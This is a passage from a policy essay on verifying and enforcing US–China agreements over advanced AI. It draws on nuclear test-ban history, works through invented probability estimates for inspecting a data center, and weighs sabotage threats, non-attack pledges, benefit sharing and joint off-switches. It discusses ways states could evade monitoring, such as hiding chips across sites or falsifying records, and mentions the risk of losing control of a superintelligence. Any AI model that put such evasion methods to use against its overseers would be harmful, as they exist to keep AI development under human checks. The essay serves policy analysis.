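Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories on those terms. The two countries instead agreed to narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987. These included a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

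A data center would be harder to inspect without exposing secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers what information inspectors might need to verify that a training run stayed below an agreed size. They might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what the training involved. The answers could reveal how fast the country can expand its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites work for the military, and how a laboratory organizes its research.

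Information that reassures a rival would also help it carry out sabotage. For example, an inspector who checks the power supply also learns which transformer to destroy. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that transparency can make a rival less hostile but better able to attack. Supporters of MAIM might accept this risk because their plan requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, but China might object because it has far less computing power, so each loss would hurt it more.

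China may also have political secrets to protect. Lonergan notes that Beijing regards AI partly as a matter of regime and party security. If the government uses a data center to censor or watch its citizens, Chinese officials might resist foreign inspectors there even if the center has nothing to do with superintelligence. American laboratories would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn how to build better models.

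### What Vaynman and Volpe propose

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian and military uses affect the chances of controlling it. In their later essay for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They reject the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's army, but AI inspectors might need access to algorithms and data that matter to many weapons and businesses.

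One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Its members could put verifiable marks in military systems, run them on special hardware or separate networks, and require explanations of the systems' decisions that humans can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to obtain advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

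Vaynman and Volpe accept that this would work only if no state could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought no large advantage, and the rules did not force companies to reveal damaging secrets. They also assume that the first country to build AGI would not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, whereas MAIM is meant for the case where it would.

The cartel would also mark only military systems, while a rival worried about superintelligence would need to recognize a dangerous research project whether or not soldiers were involved. A recursion inside a commercial laboratory would use civilian AI until it produced something worth giving to an army, so the marks would not reveal it. The proposal could still prevent other misunderstandings, such as confusion over whether a drone or a ship belongs to an army.

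### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many inspections it would take to verify a nuclear test ban. Explosions in the atmosphere are easy to detect, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes a 1958 estimate by scientists from both sides that 20 to 100 earthquakes on the continents each year would be indistinguishable from deep underground explosions of about five kilotons.

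Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961 and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies".

Khrushchev returned to the idea after the Cuban Missile Crisis, writing in December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean and the Soviet deputy foreign minister had met informally, without an interpreter. Dean had also said that only two of the inspections needed to be in areas without earthquakes, which may have added to the confusion.

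Kennedy tried to separate inspection from spying in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors traveled to a site, as long as they could confirm where they were and examine the agreed area freely. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military base, but thought the two countries could work out an arrangement for such cases. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspections unnecessary and was offering them only to get an agreement.

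In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. A made-up example suggests why neither three nor seven was obviously right. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 35% chance. If five of the 20 are secret tests, three visits have a 60% chance of finding at least one, and seven have a 92% chance.

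Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but science could not determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Three might have been enough to discourage a long series of tests. AI inspectors might have to meet a higher standard, because a state might need to complete only one secret project to gain a strategic monopoly.

In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

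### Daley's lessons for AI

Daley applies this history to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without limiting how powerful either country's AI could become. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a decisive victory would have little reason to give its rival warning.

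Coe and Vaynman argue that evidence of compliance is often mixed with secrets. Better monitoring technology can also be better at spying. Even if a laboratory sent its rival only a daily statement that it had obeyed the rules, the rival could use AI to combine months of these statements with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity records, and work out when the laboratory will finish its next model. The laboratory would also have to consider what a future AI might learn from old records.

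Daley's third lesson is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents could treat any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty, while supporters could stress the difficulty of hiding a test this way and the consequences of getting caught.

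Daley warns that these problems can make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. The other country's politicians then demand more intrusive checks, and these increase the fear of espionage. Better AI could speed up the cycle by making both monitoring and spying more effective.

Daley suggests designing each check so that the inspected country can see what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Experts trusted by both sides should also test in advance how easily someone could cheat, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

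Starting with less intrusive measures seems more realistic. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that verification in past arms agreements only partly became stricter as weapons became more dangerous. It considers lighter monitoring the most feasible kind for AI. Declarations and satellite checks could begin while engineers worked on more intrusive measures. But governments might stop there, as they did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and leave the most worrying activity unmonitored.

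Bessent said the September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing was meant to move "from opaque to more transparency", but it includes none of these measures.

### One suspicious data center

Suppose China declares a data center in Inner Mongolia with 100,000 advanced chips and says the center only serves customers. American analysts think there is a 20% chance it is secretly training a powerful model. The table applies each measure in turn, and each estimate builds on the one before. The percentages are invented.

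| Measure | What the Americans learn | Chance of this result if the site is training | Chance of this result if it is serving customers | Estimated chance of secret training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | China says that the site serves customers | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Power use hardly changes between day and night | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Chip tracking | All the declared chips are at the site | 95% | 95% | 33% |
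| On-site inspection | Fast connections link all the chips | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| Checks on computation | A month of records and slower connections reveals no training | 10% | 95% | 7% |
| AI inspector | The AI reports that the site complies | 30% | 95% | 2% |

The declaration doesn't change the estimate, because China would say the same thing whether or not it was true, but it gives the Americans something to check. Chip tracking doesn't change the estimate either, although it makes a large diversion of chips to another site less likely.

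The next results make the data center look more suspicious even if it is harmless. Steady power use could mean customers abroad are busy when it is night in China. The company might have installed fast connections to use the chips for training later. If China ended its cooperation after the on-site inspection, American analysts would be more than twice as suspicious as they were at the start and would have seen the building's layout.

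Partial transparency can therefore make sabotage more tempting, though an early result can also be reassuring. If power use had risen and fallen with the customers' day, which might happen 20% of the time at a training site and 60% of the time at one serving customers, the estimate would have dropped to about 8% without anyone entering the building. A government can't know beforehand which result it will get, so the two countries would do better to agree on the whole sequence of checks before starting, including what happens after an ambiguous result.

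The final estimate of 2% depends on the last two checks being independent. If the AI inspector reads the same records as the earlier check and someone has falsified them, its verdict adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 7%. The checks also cover only one building for a limited time. China could have moved the training run elsewhere for a month, then brought it back.

If a recursion is already under way, a month-long check may produce a correct result too late. Daley warns that an inspection that finds a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it provides "information, not a warning". Useful checks would have to run during training, and the two countries would need to agree on how to respond quickly to a problem, for example with closer inspection or a temporary loss of trade privileges.

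### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Better algorithms could make an agreed limit on computing power out of date even if inspections were perfect. Daley also points out that some models gain new abilities when given more computing power to reason with, even without further training. He defends monitoring large training runs for now because they need enough chips, power and coordination to be visible, but he does not expect this to remain a good measure.

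If a training run were spread among several companies or countries, each site might follow the rules, and inspectors would have to work out that the sites belonged to the same project. An agreement would therefore need help from other countries that have advanced chips and cloud services.

Small gaps in the chip count could also become more serious as algorithms improve. Suppose a country has two million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The missing 100,000 might be too few for a dangerous project that needs 300,000. If the number required falls by two-thirds each year, 100,000 will be enough a year later. Together at one site, the missing chips would use 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, which would be hard to hide. Divided among 20 sites, they would use only 7 megawatts at each, no more than many ordinary data centers, although training would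 probably be slower.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with secret facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that they combine their own limited information with tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigate suspicious sites. Inspectors could use the same method for AI, but an agency that shares a tip may reveal how it got the information and lose its source. The site's owner could also erase records or move the chips before inspectors arrive.

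## Which promises could reassure a rival, and would they be believed?

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival has built, but not what the rival will do with it. An AI that designs medicines might also design weapons, and the leaders who control it may change their minds or lose office. If Chinese inspectors could see inside every American data center and learned that the United States would have a superintelligence within a year, China would have more reason to attack, unless it also believed that the United States would not use the superintelligence against it.

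A promise of restraint would not be enough to reassure a rival, because a government that plans to dominate its rivals will make one as readily as a government that doesn't. Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions has this weakness. AsiaOne reports that Bessent praised the agreement in an interview and said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Chinese leaders could believe that humans would stay in charge and still fear what those humans would order.

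A promise is more believable if it involves a sacrifice that an aggressor would not make, or a limit that is hard to reverse. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the kind of sacrifice matters. When a government is about to gain a decisive advantage, spending heavily or scrapping some weapons would not prove its good intentions. An aggressive government in that position has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, so it would make the same sacrifice, wait until it was strong enough, and then break its word. The promise therefore has to carry a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks it.

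The main proposals ask for different sacrifices.

| Promise | Who gives up what | How a breach would show | What happens if one side defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack AI projects | Both give up sabotage, which matters more to the side that is behind | A missile strike is obvious, but covert sabotage may look like a fault | The victim loses some months of work and can retaliate |
| Not to start an intelligence recursion alone | Mainly the leader, which gives up its fastest way to win | Possibly not at all, if a laboratory keeps the work in-house | The other side may fall too far behind to respond |
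| Not to use an AI lead to threaten a state's survival | The leader gives up domination but keeps its lead | Through threats or an attack, probably too late | The weaker side may be unable to punish the leader |
| To share the benefits of AI | The leader gives up money, technology or part of its lead | Payments or access stop | The weaker side keeps only what it has already received |
| To install joint off-switches | Each gives up sole control of its largest data centers | A test fails, or inspectors find chips without a switch | One side keeps computing while the other's machines are off |

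### Promises not to attack or race alone

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and suggests that Washington make this official doctrine. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The pledge would be a starting point for other measures, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

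In 1988 India and Pakistan made a similar promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites every January since 1992, even though they fought each other in 1999 and 2025. A list of AI sites would likewise make it harder for an attacker to claim that it had hit one by mistake. But neither India nor Pakistan expected the other to gain power over it from a reactor on the list. A pledge not to attack AI projects would probably hold while the United States and China were only months apart in AI development, and come under the most strain if one of them began a recursion.

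A promise not to start a recursion alone would address this fear more directly. It would still allow the slow, jointly supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by banning research toward superintelligence as well as very large training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary*, each government would also have to stop anyone else in its territory from exceeding the training limit. Developers would have to report smaller but still substantial training runs, including their code and data, to an international body.

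The United States would give up more than China by promising to forgo recursion, because it is ahead and has far more computing power. A country that cheated could also gain years of progress from a few undetected months of recursion. Its rival might never catch up, whereas a country attacked in violation of a non-attack pledge can usually rebuild.

The politics are also unpromising. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged Trump and Xi to slow development of the most advanced AI together and issue a joint statement about it. About a week after Xi's September visit to Washington, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused.

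### The fear of "trampling"

Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide such an advantage, but warn that fear of it could lead a rival to start a war. They therefore want the United States to find ways to promise credibly that it would not trample anyone, even if it could. The United States could keep its lead while making this promise, so it would give up less than it would by halting AI development.

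Patell and Guest model the problem as a simple game. The United States first decides how much it will lose if it breaks its promise. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The promise works if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination, because even that government would then gain nothing overall by breaking its word.

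A penalty that large is hard to find. A fine that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Disapproval from other countries matters less to a government that no longer needs them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the United States gained from it.

American leaders may also change. In the game, a rival that trusts the present government refrains from preventive war only if the chance that the United States later turns aggressive is no more than c/V, where c is the rival's loss from a preventive war and V is its loss if the United States trampled it. If those losses are 2 and 10, the limit is 20%. American presidents serve four-year terms, so Beijing would have to judge leaders who were not yet in office.

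Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, because each is weak alone. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could open its most secret AI weapons programs to more oversight. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before a first strike, and close the exceptions that let presidents hide covert operations from most members.

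One earlier bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so it might fall outside that definition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that they are nearly ready.

More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would avoid the weakness of an ordinary deposit, which a government could withdraw before it attacked. But a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to believe that nobody could fool the weapons' sensors and that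 the United States had no other weapons capable of a first strike. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. It may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it for trampling. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 60%, 50% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 24% chance of trampling, which is above the 20% limit, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure from 80% to 60%, the total falls to 18% and the rival holds back. A rival that was certain of the first two would need much more reassurance, because the last figure would have to fall to 20%. The promise might also be needed only until the rival caught up.

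A promise that leaves some doubt may still prevent a war, which is a good answer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that no assurance could remove the threat of sabotage. But the calculation behind this answer covers only the fear that the United States will deliberately trample a rival, not the fear that it will lose control of its AI.

Sharing safety research could help with that fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An American laboratory that found a better way to control advanced AI could share it for the same reason. Sharing it would also suggest that Washington wanted to avoid a race. But some methods for controlling a model might also make it more useful,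 so laboratories would be reluctant to share them.

### Sharing the benefits

A country that leads in AI could offer its rival money, medicines or cheap access to its models. If the United States led, this would make its lead less frightening to China in ordinary times, but the United States could end the arrangement whenever it liked. China would also become more dependent on American technology, so the United States could use the threat of cutting off access to control it.

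Sharing the technology itself is harder to reverse. An article in Lawfare proposes that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world and obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. Once both had copies of the model, neither could take the other's away. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and each country would have to trust that the other wasn't using what it had learned in a secret laboratory.

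The United States and China would also have to agree on who gives up what first. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after an international authority had taken control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the plan failed. American officials would similarly want proof that China had no secret project before they handed over their best models, while Chinese officials would want the models before they opened all their laboratories.

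### Who should hold the off-switch?

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches without settling who could use them. If either government could shut down the other's data centers, it could stop a secret recursion, but it could also cripple its rival during a crisis over Taiwan. If both had to agree, a cheater could refuse. One compromise would let either government order a pause of a few days that applied to both countries' largest training sites. A government that used the switch would then lose computing time too, which should discourage casual use.

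A switch could also trigger automatically if a monitoring system detected a breach. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions. An off-switch built into chips would not need other governments to enforce it. But it would be a tempting target for hackers, and a false alarm could shut down a harmless project. A state could also evade the switch by secretly building a data center without it.

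### How much trust is enough?

The earlier example of the commitment problem can show how strongly a rival must believe a promise. In that example, all later stakes together were worth 9 today. If the lagging state lost 2 by attacking, an attack now was worth 3 to it and waiting was worth only 1.

Suppose the leader promises the lagging state 30% of all later stakes. If the lagging state thinks there is a 75% chance that the leader will keep the promise, waiting is worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 × 0.75, or just over 3, so it holds back. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, even a promise of all later stakes would not be enough, because waiting would be worth 1 + 9 × 1 × 0.2, or 2.8.

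Promises of money or good behavior are least credible when the rival most needs them, because the leader could break them once it was strong enough. A model the rival already has, or chips in a country the leader doesn't control, would give the rival something to rely on even then. But these arrangements require the leader to give up more, so it is less likely to offer them before a crisis.

### No first use and the 2015 hacking agreement

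The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. Western governments mostly dismissed this as propaganda. East German military files made public after reunification suggested that Warsaw Pact plans had still included early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first has been easier to believe because its forces were consistent with it. For decades China had a small arsenal and kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. A government planning to strike first would probably not have accepted those limits. Now that China is building many more missiles and preparing to launch them on warning of an attack, outsiders have less evidence beyond China's word.

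In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft the year before and was preparing sanctions. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply by the spring of 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can't have been the only cause. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

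The agreement had advantages that an AI pledge would lack. It banned a narrow kind of theft that American companies could often detect, and Washington could impose sanctions if China cheated. It also left both governments free to spy for national security. Stolen model weights could help both a company and an army, so under a similar rule for AI, the two sides would argue over whether a theft was for commercial gain or national security.

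### Threatening and reassuring at once

Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes that stopping will keep him safe. A state can therefore threaten sabotage and promise restraint at once, if each depends on what its rival does. It could say that it would sabotage a secret recursion but leave other AI projects alone. Mazarr's pledge would rule out the threat entirely, so a government would have to choose between his plan and MAIM, or limit the pledge to projects that follow agreed rules.

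States have good reason to doubt that giving in will keep them safe. In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

False alarms would weaken the assurance even if the government making it was sincere. If a harmless state set off an alarm in 5% of months, as in the earlier example, and its rival attacked after every alarm, the harmless state would have a 46% chance of being attacked at least once within a year. If alarms occurred in only 0.5% of harmless months, the chance would fall to 6%. By reducing false alarms, inspections make the promise more believable as well as the threat more accurate.

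Preparing for sabotage could undermine a promise to carry it out only if the rival breaks a rule. Engineers who found malware hidden in one of the rival's data centers could not tell whether the attacker would wait for a violation before using it.

The United States would also need to know that if it held back, China would not race ahead. If it gave up a recursion because China threatened its data centers, and China then started one in secret, the United States would have handed China the lead. So a Chinese promise not to attack would be of little use without a believable promise not to race.
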